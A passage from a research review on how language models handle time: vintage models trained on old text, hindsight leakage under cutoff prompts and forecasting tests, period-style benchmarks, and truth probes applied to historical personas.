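However, the increase began too early, with relative surprise already climbing in the 1820s. Court officials did not compile the chronicle of the reign that began in 1821 until 1856, so a collection that stops at 1840 has few records of the previous twenty years. People write much of what is recorded about any event long after it happens. This delay presumably affects English models too, and Luo and colleagues indeed found that surprise starts to rise shortly before a model's cutoff.

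To check that the missing records were responsible, Liu trained two smaller models on the same books and gave one an extra 2.7% of text, mostly the later court records. For events up to the 1810s, the two models' surprise differed by at most 2%. The difference grew to 7% from the 1820s, where the added records begin, and was between 10% and 20% from the 1840s. The extra text reduced the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16.

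Liu concludes that the measure tracks how much of each year's written record a model has learned from, and can't establish a single cutoff year. It also doesn't detect contamination. His first, faulty model had a ratio of 1.09, and so did another researcher's model whose training text included the test history. Of his tests, only the list of reigns revealed the later text in the faulty model.

Post-cutoff surprise confirms that most later text is absent from the training data. It provides little evidence about whether a model has anything beyond *b*(*t*), because the surprise depends on whether the training data contains authors' accounts.

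### A model for every year from 2013 to 2024

A cutoff date is easier to enforce with recent text. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, trained twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024, on about 100 billion tokens each. They filtered web pages by the date a crawler copied them. A page copied in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s but not in 2016, so errors in these dates don't let in text from after the cutoff. Dating a whole series by its first volume can let in such text, because later volumes are newer than their listed date.

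Each model's perplexity on quarterly company headlines began to rise around its own training cutoff. Every model was tested on the same headlines, so a peculiarity of the headlines can't explain why the rise started later in models with later cutoffs.

Yan and colleagues then used the models to estimate what hindsight is worth. For 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024, a model had to classify the news as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. Let *s*ᶠ be the answer (1, −1 or 0) of the model whose cutoff was the year before the headline, and *s*ᵇ the answer of the 2024 model, whose text could include the aftermath. They fitted the next day's return *r* as

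*r* = β₁*s*ᶠ + β₂(*s*ᵇ − *s*ᶠ) + other terms

where the other terms allow for differences between companies and days. If hindsight added nothing, β₂ would be zero. In fact, a difference of one standard deviation between the two answers went with an extra return of 0.264 percentage points, in the direction of the later model's answer. The earlier models' own answers, analysed separately, were worth 0.283 points per standard deviation. Hindsight leakage can thus be almost as large as the genuine effect a researcher is trying to measure.

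Some of the gap could instead be due to the later models being slightly better in general. Their average score on standard tests rose from 39.4 for the 2013 model to 41.8 for the 2024 one. Yan and colleagues consider differences in data quality an unlikely explanation. The earlier models' success doesn't require a world model. Anyone would read a headline about doubled profits as good news, and a model that reproduces that reading will predict returns whenever prices take a day to adjust.

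### Forecasts, discoveries and period opinion

*On what data is it trained?*, a Hacker News discussion of Ranke-4B, quotes the project's example of asking the 1913 version about the gravest dangers to peace. The answer was tensions in the Balkans or the ambitions of Austria and Germany, which the project attributes to the newspapers of 1913. The model was repeating period opinion, *b*(1913), which was well founded in this case. The answer looks like foresight to a modern reader because war broke out there a year later.

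The surprise measurements can't show whether a model forecasts better than people did at the time, because they cover only events that happened, not the alternatives. A cleaner test would measure TypewriterLM's surprise at two sentences with the same words, "Wilson defeated Hughes in 1916" and "Hughes defeated Wilson in 1916". Both men were public figures before 1913, so neither name should be new to the model. The difference in bits between the sentences would be a forecast that could be compared with those made at the time.

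Scientific discoveries test a model differently from later events, because the facts discovered were already true when the training text was written. Light travelled without an ether in 1880, so a model that inferred this from text of the time would have got *w*(*t*) right where *b*(*t*) was wrong. The outcome of the 1916 election, by contrast, was not yet a fact in 1913, so no record of the world at that date could contain it.

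Levine and colleagues list inventions that talkie might be asked to come up with, including Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and a 1942 patent for photocopying, but they report no results for them. They also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. The closest result in their announcement comes from a programming test, in which they showed vintage models a few working Python programs and asked for new ones, allowing a hundred attempts at each problem. The models solved a few problems, always with a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, talkie received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and correctly wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This took a modest inference about something absent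 from its training text, but the examples supplied nearly everything it needed.

Michael Hla has tested GPT-1900 directly on physics. He used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, to train one version to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect and the radiation of hot bodies (*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*). That version scored 0.58 on his physics evaluation, and a later one scored higher.

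That score can't be credited to the old text alone. Someone who knows the later physics chose the observations and told the model that they contradict the physics it learned, whereas physicists in 1900 had to work out for themselves which of many unexplained results mattered. The rewards presumably also reflect modern knowledge of the right explanation. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 base model "includes some post-1900 data", which is why Hla also built a stricter version. Luo and colleagues note that modern models wrote the answers Hla used to train GPT-1900 to follow instructions.

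A related model, *GPT-1905*, would suit a test about the ether. It has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text from before Einstein's 1905 papers. That text covers Lorentz's electron theory, which kept the ether and contained the formula that relativity later reinterpreted. The formula would point a modern model towards relativity, but it should make GPT-1905 favour the ether, because writers of the time used it in ether theories. Researchers could describe the measurements available in 1904, follow them with each explanation in the vocabulary of the time, and compare the log loss. If the loss were lower for the explanation without an ether, neither hindsight nor the opinion of the period would account for it. Even then, choosing between two explanations written by a modern author is much easier than arriving at the right one.

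### How much text, whose text and how legible

A failure on such a test would mean little at present, because the models are weak. TypewriterLM can't recall most of the major events covered in its training text, so it would not be surprising if it failed to infer what a few scattered experimental papers implied. Evans estimates that a leading model might need 50 trillion words, almost two hundred times the number of tokens talkie was trained on. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, which they estimate is enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

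They also trained a model with talkie's design on modern web pages, using the same amount of computation. The modern model did better than talkie on standard tests, and leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 closed only about half of the gap. They suspect that the subjects old text covers and the quality of its transcription explain much of the rest.

Every page from before 1931 had to be scanned and converted to text by character-recognition software. For the same amount of computation, training on the raw output of conventional software was only 30% as effective as training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer software built on language models reads old print more accurately, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts, which is worse than a garbled word when the aim is to train only on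 old text. Scanning errors also make it harder to detect modern text that has leaked into a collection. In Kocur's Polish collection, an encyclopedia appeared to mention the year 1989, but this was a misreading of 1289.

The survival of texts is a harder problem, because hindsight has influenced which ones were kept. Evans describes a shadow that the future casts on past data, since people store what they care about. Göttlich and colleagues report a similar warning from a workshop participant about unequal archives, digitisation and the dominance of certain languages. TypewriterLM's text is mostly American and British, and Kocur could not include the Polish National Library's newspapers because its server blocked access when he collected his text. If libraries kept and scanned more books by scientists who turned out to be right, a vintage model would favour the truth for a reason unrelated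 to inference. Matching true and false statements by how often the *surviving* text asserts them would remove most of this bias, but not the influence of arguments and evidence that survived for only one side.

Cleaning can also remove the most important evidence. To get rid of garbled scans, Kocur dropped long lines in which fewer than 55% of the words were alphabetic. In the documents he checked, those lines contained 52% of all the digits. The rule mostly removed lines from price lists and tables in his collection, but in nineteenth-century physics papers it would delete tables of measurements, the part of a paper most likely to contradict its theory.

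## Modern models asked to answer from an earlier date

A vintage model has no later knowledge, apart from leaks in its training text. A modern model has that knowledge and would need to leave it out. If it keeps each period's beliefs separate, telling it to answer from 1990 should be enough. When asked whether the Soviet Union will still exist in 1995, it should give roughly the odds that people gave in 1990, unaffected by the collapse in 1991. In the earlier notation, it would predict from *b*(1990) alone. A time-indexed world model that derived those beliefs from events up to 1990 would also pass this test, so the test mainly measures how well a model separates periods.

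### Prompts that impose a cutoff

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, wrote two prompts for making a model answer from an earlier date. One tells the model to use only what was publicly known before a given year, and adds that its memory ends on 31 December of the year before. The other lets the model think step by step silently, but forbids it to reason about anything from that year or later. Both ask for an answer without an explanation.

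They tested the prompts on three sets of questions. The factual set has 675 yes-or-no questions about things that have changed since 1960, such as whether people in India can use TikTok, which the government banned in 2020. The semantic set has 303 words that are new or have changed their meaning. With a cutoff around 2010, for example, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. The counterfactual set has 689 questions about things that a later event altered, and the questions don't mention that event. One of them reads:

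> Assuming you were in 2019, what year would UEFA Euro 2020 be scheduled for?

The correct answer is 2020. A model that uses later knowledge answers 2021, because the pandemic delayed the football tournament by a year.

On the factual and counterfactual sets, a prompt succeeds if it makes the model switch from the modern answer to the earlier one. Averaged over both prompts and three models (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1), the success rate was 82.5% on the factual set, 70.0% on the semantic set and 19.2% on the counterfactual set. Gao and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The table gives the success rate for each prompt in turn.

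| Model | Factual | Semantic | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.6% / 76.4% | 57.8% / 57.1% | 15.2% / 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% / 86.5% | 74.6% / 69.3% | 14.4% / 20.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84.1% / 84.6% | 66.7% / 66.7% | 72.3% / 70.1% |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 89.9% / 88.7% | 56.8% / 61.7% | 47.8% / 53.3% |

The semantic scores are less impressive than they look. A definition given with a cutoff counts as a success if an embedding model places it even slightly closer to the old meaning than the definition given without one. A random change of wording would presumably succeed about half the time.

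The counterfactual questions are harder because nothing in them shows which knowledge comes from after the cutoff. If a question asks who is president, the model only has to pick the name that goes with the year. To reject "2021" as the answer to the question about Euro 2020, the model has to work out that the date depended on the pandemic, which came after the cutoff, and then what people expected before it. A reasoning model can work through these steps before answering, which is probably why DeepSeek-R1 did so much better than DeepSeek-V3. Gao and colleagues suggest that models also fail because much training text has no dates, and because their later training may have included no prompts of this kind.

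### Better prompts, and a problem with the questions

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve on the first of these prompts. Before answering, the model must write a sentence stating its cutoff in one version, and a sentence about relevant events and their years in another. They also tried the usual request to think step by step. The table shows how often each model chose the correct earlier answer to the counterfactual questions.

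| Prompt | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff only | 39.0% | 50.5% | 61.6% |
| Cutoff, then step-by-step reasoning | 32.6% | 25.1% | 61.2% |
| Cutoff, then restating it | 53.2% | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| Cutoff, then restating it and recalling events | 58.6% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's score. It can lead a model to write out facts from after the cutoff and then base its answer on them. In one example, a model given a cutoff of 2005 was asked when YouTube launched its Partner Program, and one of the options was "Never launched". Under the step-by-step prompt, the model recounted the company's history from its founding in 2005 and answered 2007. When it began by stating that its information ended in 2004, it chose "Never launched".

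With the original prompt, GPT-4o scored 56.7% in Asai and colleagues' study, against 14.4% by the same measure in Gao and colleagues' earlier paper. Asai and colleagues had removed every question that any of their models got wrong without a cutoff, and they offered four options where Gao and colleagues describe two. Neither change obviously explains a fourfold difference. GPT-4o also scored only 64.7% on the filtered factual questions, so the contrast between direct and indirect questions was much smaller than in the earlier paper.

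Some of the answer keys are doubtful too. One question, with a cutoff of 2010, is which country hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations. Equatorial Guinea hosted it after Morocco withdrew, and the key lists Morocco as the earlier answer. But African football's governing body didn't choose Morocco until January 2011, so the key's answer also depends on knowledge from after the cutoff.

Asai and colleagues also built a test with 900 historical events, 100 from each century since the thirteenth. They asked whether an event of a given name had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. With the plain cutoff prompt, Llama 3.3 correctly answered no in 67.3% of cases when the cutoff was in the year of the event, and in 74.9% when it was nine years earlier. The combined prompt scored about 90% at every distance. However, the right answer is always no, so a prompt that made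 the model deny more events regardless of date would also score higher. The test would need some events from before the cutoff to rule that out.

### Forecasting events whose outcomes are in the training text

Researchers often want to test a model's forecasts on past events, because waiting for new ones takes months or years. They could use any past event if a prompt could make the model ignore what it learned about later dates. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using about 470 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting site. They told nine models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. The models' training text could have included the outcomes of about 200 questions, but the outcomes of about 275 were too recent to be in it.

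They scored each forecast *p* with the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The measure of leakage is

Δ = mean Brier score on the recent questions − mean Brier score on the older questions

If the prompt removed all effect of the known outcomes, and the two groups were equally hard, Δ would be zero. Without the prompt, the models did much better on the older questions. The prompt closed 48% of the gap overall. It closed 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and international affairs, where elections and wars receive far more coverage.

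When the models also had to write out their reasoning, Δ was 0.067 for ordinary models and 0.097 for reasoning models. Yet an automated check found no references to later events in the written reasoning in 98.2% of cases for ordinary models and 98.8% for reasoning models. In a sample of 36 cases, people agreed with the check 94% of the time. A forecast can therefore benefit from later knowledge even when the written reasoning doesn't mention it.

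Sometimes the leak was obvious. Asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100%. Its reasoning included the claim that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified, which they did months after the cutoff it had been given. Another of the paper's examples is weaker evidence of a leak. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, citing how rarely wars end so quickly. Li and colleagues think it was probably justifying an outcome it had learned, but a sensible forecaster in January 2023 could have said the same.

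The recent questions may have been harder for the models, which could account for part of Δ. Human forecasters found the two groups about equally difficult, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, but they made their forecasts within two weeks of each question's opening. The prompt told the models to forecast everything from January 2023, so even a model that followed this instruction perfectly would have had to forecast further ahead on the recent questions.

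A comparison between two models avoids this problem. DeepSeek-V3.2's training text covered most or all of the last quarter of 2024, while GPT-5.1's stopped in September. On questions that resolved in that quarter, DeepSeek's Brier score was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204. On questions too recent for either model's training text, DeepSeek was slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21. DeepSeek's advantage on the earlier questions came from text it had been prompted to ignore, which could have included the outcomes themselves or only news from shortly before them.

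### Wording, and training against leakage

How well a model keeps to a cutoff date depends partly on how the instruction is worded. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" produced less leakage of later information than "Assume today is May 1, 2009". The instruction also worked better before the question than after it. If a model had a single setting for the date of its knowledge, these differences should hardly matter.

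The main test asks for the exact date of an unexpected event, with a cutoff 1, 14 or 30 days before it. For example, a question with a cutoff of 10 June 2018 asks when rescuers brought twelve boys and their football coach out of a flooded cave in Thailand. The right response is "I don't know", and giving the actual date, 10 July 2018, counts as leakage. The table includes three commercial models from early 2026 and a small open model.

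| Model | 1 day before | 14 days before | 30 days before | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 80.8% | 76.2% | 73.9% | 76.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 after critique training | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

The one-day figures probably overstate leakage, because when the cutoff is the day before an event, a model that guesses "tomorrow" gives the right date. Such guesses could explain why leakage falls steeply for GPT-5.4 and Claude as the cutoff moves back, but they can't explain Gemini's 40.5% at thirty days.

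Critique training, the method in the last row, fine-tunes the small model to write comments on sample answers instead of showing it ideal ones. GPT-5.4 wrote the comments used for training, which explain which statements were impossible to know at the cutoff and end with a verdict. Ding and colleagues argue that imitating good answers isn't enough, because the same answer can be acceptable for one cutoff and not for another. Critique training was by far the most effective method. Fine-tuning Qwen on ideal answers reduced its average leakage to 35.5%, and adding a few worked examples to the prompt reduced it to 21.8%.

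However, a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would score a perfect 0%. In a more informative task, the model has to give several facts about a topic as of an earlier date, and is scored on both the share of its claims that leak later information and the share that earlier sources support. Critique training reduced leakage from 21.8% to 14.0% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 23.3% to 11.8% in a 14-billion-parameter one. The share of supported claims rose by about four points in each, so the models weren't just making fewer claims. When the comments checked only whether claims were true, and ignored the cutoff, leakage in the smaller model stayed at 22.0%. The results from Ding and colleagues are good evidence that a model can learn to take the cutoff into account, although about one claim in eight still leaked later information.

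### Writing in the voice of a period

A model's style can also show that its text is modern. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published from 1905 to 1914, along with each book's publication year, and asked it to continue them in the same style. A separate model, trained to date American prose from 1810 to 2009, then estimated when each continuation was written.

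The estimates for GPT-4o peaked in the twenty-first century. The researchers compared them with the estimates for real passages using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.310 when GPT-4o received one example and 0.350 when it received twenty, so more examples didn't help. It was 0.006 for GPT-1914, a small vintage model, and 0.002 for GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on about two thousand passages from the period.

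Fine-tuning solved the problem by this measure, but human readers could still often identify the real text. The researchers chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently at the time, such as beriberi, which doctors then often blamed on a fungus instead of a poor diet. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on some of these passages and asked it about the rest. Expert readers then saw four answers to each question and had to pick the one from a real book. They picked the real one 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and the untuned GPT-4o-mini's 4%. Depending on the model, up to 20% of the answers included disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which reveal later knowledge.

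*Chronologic*, which Underwood and other researchers published in September 2026, tests newer models on a wider range of tasks. It has 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context, which often includes the writer as well as the date. One asks how a 1922 book by the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu might describe the British official Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. Basu wrote that Indians had introduced it, and that the Hindu College existed long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One wrong answer, from an 1882 British government report, credits Macaulay. Both opinions come from the period, so the date alone doesn't determine which answer is right.

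The benchmark uses Claude models to judge content. For simple questions, an answer passes if the judge rates it at least as good as the real one. For writing tasks, the judge scores the answer against several real and wrong answers, on a scale where real period answers average 90. Two other tools judge style. One predicts the date of the prose, and the other classifies it as real or machine-written. Scores in the table run from 0 to 100, except the dating error, which is positive when the prose seems too modern.

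| Model | Missing text | Writing tasks | Knowledge and inference | Date fidelity | Dating error (years) | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 (chat version) | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 79.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 2.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 | −1.9 | 28.1 |
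| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 6.6 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 4.0 | 23.7 |

The 2025 finding that prompting fails to produce period style is out of date. GPT-4o's prose seemed 79 years too modern, but GPT-6 Astra's was off by only four years. Recent models still don't write convincing period prose, because they exaggerate whatever is distinctive about old writing, with too many "thees" and "thous" and excessively pious women. Training on old bird names may have produced a similar caricature.

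The models use the context. When GPT-5.4 received contexts that belonged to other questions, its score on writing tasks fell from 68.0 to 54.3. When reasoning models were shown one of their own poor answers beside the real one, they picked the real one in 71% to 84% of cases. So part of the problem is producing an answer that fits the period, even when the model has enough information to recognise one.

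*Chronologic* also measures the probability that open models assign to real and wrong answers, without having them generate text. The base version of talkie-1930 did best on this test, picking the right missing text in 39.5% of cases. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 did so in 10.8%, which is worse than guessing. Modern phrasing made the wrong answers more probable for Qwen, even though the prompt named the period.

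None of these scores measures hindsight leakage directly. The benchmark includes 62 questions that a model should decline to answer because nobody knew the answer at the time, but it groups them with other questions under knowledge and inference.

### Three explanations of leakage

Models may have dated answers for things people often write about with dates, such as who held an office, but mostly just the outcome for everything else, since people write far more about what happened than about what they had expected to happen. This would explain why models changed their answers to most of the direct factual questions, and why the earlier experiments on years in questions found different answers stored for different years. It would also explain why the models' forecasts benefited from later events even when their reasoning didn't mention them. The forecasting results are the best evidence for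 a less plausible explanation, that a model has a single record of how things turned out and a date in the prompt only changes how it presents that record. However, a single record can't fully explain the results on factual questions.

Leakage could also occur because models strongly favour recent or frequent text. This would explain why Qwen preferred modern phrasing, and why cutoff prompts worked worst on heavily reported political events. But models don't always drift towards the present. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave models real monthly economic data, with the date changed by five and a half years, and asked for market predictions. In all six models of the 2026 generation, the predictions moved towards the mood of the false date, becoming gloomier when it fell in a crisis such as late 2008. The three 2024 models for which Jia could measure this showed no clear effect. The study has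 a single author and relies mainly on one economic task, but it indicates that a date can lead newer models to draw on what they associate with the whole period. It doesn't show whether those associations come from what people believed in 2008 or from what later writers said about 2008, since both were gloomy.

The remaining explanation is that models follow the instruction poorly. The effects of wording and position support this, as do the gains from having a model restate its cutoff, since none of these changes what the model has stored. Critique training also appears to improve how a model applies a cutoff more than its knowledge of each period. But poor compliance doesn't explain the forecasts well, because reasoning models complied with the cutoff in almost everything they wrote and their forecasts still showed the larger gap. The instruction seems to control what a model mentions better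 than what influences its answer. Similarly, stating a date changes the year a small model gives but usually not the year implied by its verb tenses.

All three probably contribute, in proportions that depend on the question. If so, modern models separate the beliefs of different periods much less cleanly than a formula with one *b*(*t*) for each date suggests. That is a problem for both hypotheses, because a model with a clean record of either beliefs or events at each date could have passed these tests.

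Leakage also makes it harder to test modern models on superseded beliefs. If a model told to answer from 1880 denies that the ether exists, it may be drawing on later physics, as a model given a Victorian persona may.

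## What truth probes show about beliefs that were later abandoned

A model that says the ether exists while playing a Victorian may still represent that claim as false. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave models the personas of historical people and used a truth probe on their activations to test whether the models came to represent those people's since-abandoned beliefs as true. The studies of office-holders dealt with facts that had changed, not with abandoned beliefs like these.

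### Fifteen personas and their mistakes

The researchers ran the main experiments on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and repeated the central ones on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3. Ten of the 15 personas are real people, including Herodotus, Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon. The other five are types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer.

For each persona, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements in each of several categories, half about the persona's own field and half about general matters. The main comparison is between two kinds of statement that are false today. Period beliefs are claims that the persona or their contemporaries would have accepted. Rejected claims cover similar topics, but the persona would also have considered them false. Since both kinds are false, a difference between them should come from what people believed at the time.

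The truth probe is a logistic regression fitted to the model's activations on 800 true and 800 false simple factual statements from a collection by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark. It takes the activations at a statement's last token and outputs a log-odds score, which is higher when the activations are more like those for true statements. Fine-tuning can change how a model represents truth, so the researchers also trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model. They rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

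### One statement, step by step

One of Darwin's period beliefs is "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". The researchers first gave the model this sentence without a persona and recorded the probe's score. They then added a system prompt that told the model it was Darwin, in England around 1882, described his cautious way of writing and ruled out any knowledge of DNA or later science. After this prompt, they gave the same sentence as a user message and recorded the score again. Putting the sentence in the model's own turn instead made little difference to the results.

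Another version replaced this prompt with up to 32 first-person questions and answers about Darwin's life, placed before the sentence, and the model had to work out who was speaking. For the fine-tuned version, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 300 questions as Darwin, and the model was trained on the answers. The questions were the same for all 15 personas. The paper's example questions are about who the speaker is, whether people can change, and which smell brings back memories. None of these requires an opinion on the ether, so this training may have taught the model to sound like Darwin without teaching it much of what he believed about physics.

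The most thorough method was Open Character Training. The researchers wrote a short description of each persona's voice and worldview, and trained the model to prefer answers that fitted the description over its usual answers. They then trained the model on descriptions of itself written in character.

### How far the period's beliefs moved

After fine-tuning on the 300 answers, Llama behaved as intended, speaking as the right person in 98.4% of its answers to questions about its identity. But the average score of the period beliefs rose by only 0.05, to 0.43, compared with 0.86 for claims that were true both then and now.

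A score of 0.43 doesn't show that a model half-believes a statement. The period beliefs must have scored about 0.38 before the fine-tuning, and without a persona the rejected claims scored nearly the same as the period beliefs. Both kinds of statement are apparently harder for the probe to classify than the simple falsehoods that define zero on the scale. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that a middling score may mean either that a model has little support for a statement or its negation, or that the probe is bad at telling the two apart. They trained separate probes for true, false and neither, using invented names for the third group, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They found a distinct signal for "neither" in the 16 open models they tested. A probe with only two classes can't show whether an abandoned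 theory belongs in this third group.

The probe can detect shifts larger than 0.05. When Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on harmful medical advice, which causes emergent misalignment, the probe's scores for statements that denied historical atrocities or praised those responsible rose by 0.28 on average. An insensitive probe alone therefore probably doesn't explain the small change under a historical persona.

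### Why period beliefs can stay false and still be favoured

The researchers also found that every method pushed period beliefs towards "false" less than it pushed rejected claims. The table gives the average change in the original probe's score, in log-odds, at layer 30 of Llama.

| Kind of statement | System prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple truths that hold in every period | −2.38 | −2.55 |
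| True then and now | −1.61 | −1.00 |
| Period beliefs | −0.91 | −0.07 |
| Rejected claims | −1.88 | −1.67 |
| Absurd falsehoods | −1.99 | −2.11 |

Probe scores fell for all statements, including plain truths, so much of the change is a shift in the probe's zero point rather than a loss of belief. Under the system prompt, period beliefs fell by 0.97 less than rejected claims. The 0.97 compares two changes, while the 0.43 describes where period beliefs ended up relative to true and false statements. With Darwin's persona, the probe can score the ether as somewhat less false than a false claim that Darwin would have rejected, even if both remain well short of true.

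However, layer 30 is a poor place to measure this. When the researchers tested the original probe on ordinary true and false statements in chat format, it did no better than chance in layers 24 to 30, but its AUC reached 0.92 at layer 56. The gap between period beliefs and rejected claims remained at layer 56, measuring 0.86 log-odds for the system prompt and 0.93 for fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning gap vanished (−0.03) when the researchers used a new probe for each fine-tuned model and the scale from 0 to 1. For ordinary fine-tuning on Llama, the evidence that the model favours period beliefs therefore depends on the probe and scale.

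Much of the effect in Llama may also come from the fact that some historical person is speaking, whoever that person is. In a test with 32 biographical facts, the gap at layer 30 was 0.88 when the facts belonged to the persona, 0.67 when they came from the other personas' lives, and at least 0.33 for neutral facts about the world. In Qwen, only the matching biography produced a gap.

### Character training and the behavioural tests

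Probes may be misleading, so the researchers also tested how firmly the models held the beliefs. They put a period belief into the model's own earlier answer and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether the model defended the claim. In another test, the model answered a question that depended on the claim, and the judge decided whether the answer was consistent with it.

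| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Fine-tuning | Character training |
|---|---|---|
| Period beliefs defended | 14.2% | 62.3% |
| Rejected claims defended | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| Further answers consistent with the period belief | 34.5% | 70.1% |
| Gain of period beliefs over rejected claims, 0–1 scale | −0.03 | +0.20 |

The fine-tuned model defended claims that were true both in the period and today in 64.9% of cases, so it didn't give way to every objection. But it often withdrew a belief from the period while still speaking in character. A person from 1882 would have been puzzled to hear that many experts disagreed about the ether, and probably wouldn't have given up the belief so easily.

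Character training had a much larger effect. Period beliefs gained relative to rejected claims for all 15 personas. The trained models were also 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original model to deny modern truths that their personas would have rejected. In Qwen, the gain was smaller, at 0.09, but it also appeared for every persona.

The size of the internal shift is uncertain, because character training also changed the direction along which Llama separated true from false statements. The gain was only 0.04 with the original probe and scale, but 0.39 with the original direction and a new scale. The gain measured with a new probe persisted when the researchers removed from the activations the direction that best separated period beliefs from rejected claims, which suggests that this probe had not just learned to recognise the topics of the period. Even so, the uncertainty is a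 reason to put more weight on the behavioural results than on any single probe score.

Probe scores are also only loosely related to whether the model defends a statement. Within a persona, the correlation between the two was 0.21, using scores from layer 30 of the fine-tuned model.

### A modern verdict beside the old belief

The results suggest that a model can represent whether a claim is true by modern standards separately from who would have accepted it. The truth probe hardly distinguished period beliefs from rejected claims, with average scores of −1.10 and −0.97 respectively. A different linear probe could tell them apart with 95.2% accuracy. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth probe's, although, as with the probe for changed facts, the angle itself means little.

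Part of the 95.2% may reflect how Claude wrote the statements. Claude was told to write superseded theories and old medical errors for the period beliefs, and to include invented historical events among the rejected claims. A probe could learn this difference in subject matter without representing what Victorians believed. Pairs matched by subject, such as "Light travels through an ether" and "Light travels through an ocean of mercury", would be a better test.

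A persona prompt doesn't seem to replace the modern verdict with the period's. This could help explain why models told to answer from an earlier date still leak later knowledge. If the 2024 verdict is still in the activations while a model writes as someone from 1882, it can influence the answer. The probe doesn't show that it does. To test this, researchers would have to change the verdict by activation patching and see whether the persona's answers changed.

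### The modern verdict is also a belief

Judging the two hypotheses requires knowing what the truth probe has learned to detect. Its 1,600 training statements are simple facts, for which being true and being accepted today coincide. The period beliefs don't separate truth from current acceptance either, because the prompt for writing them specified claims that are false "by modern scientific/historical consensus", and a language model trained on recent text selected those claims.

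| Statement | True | Accepted today | Accepted in 1882 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes |
| Light travels through an ether | no | no | yes |
| The continents have moved | yes | yes | no |
| An error made by authors of every period | no | yes | yes |

Claims about the ether and the continents can show that a probe does not track the opinion of 1882. Only the last row, for errors that everyone still makes, can show whether it tracks the truth or today's opinion. Nobody can give an example for that row, because once someone has identified an error, not everyone makes it.

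A truth probe that gives the ether a low score may be measuring truth, or it may be measuring only agreement with a well-informed later historian, since the model also predicts text by such historians. A correct verdict on Piltdown Man would fit both explanations too.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad make a similar objection to truth probes in general. Researchers label training statements according to human knowledge, then treat the probe's output as the model's own view. If the model's view differs from human knowledge, the probe may reproduce the labels better than it reveals what the model has learned. For an old theory, the labels also depend on when they were assigned, since a researcher in 1882 would have included the existence of the ether among the 800 true statements.

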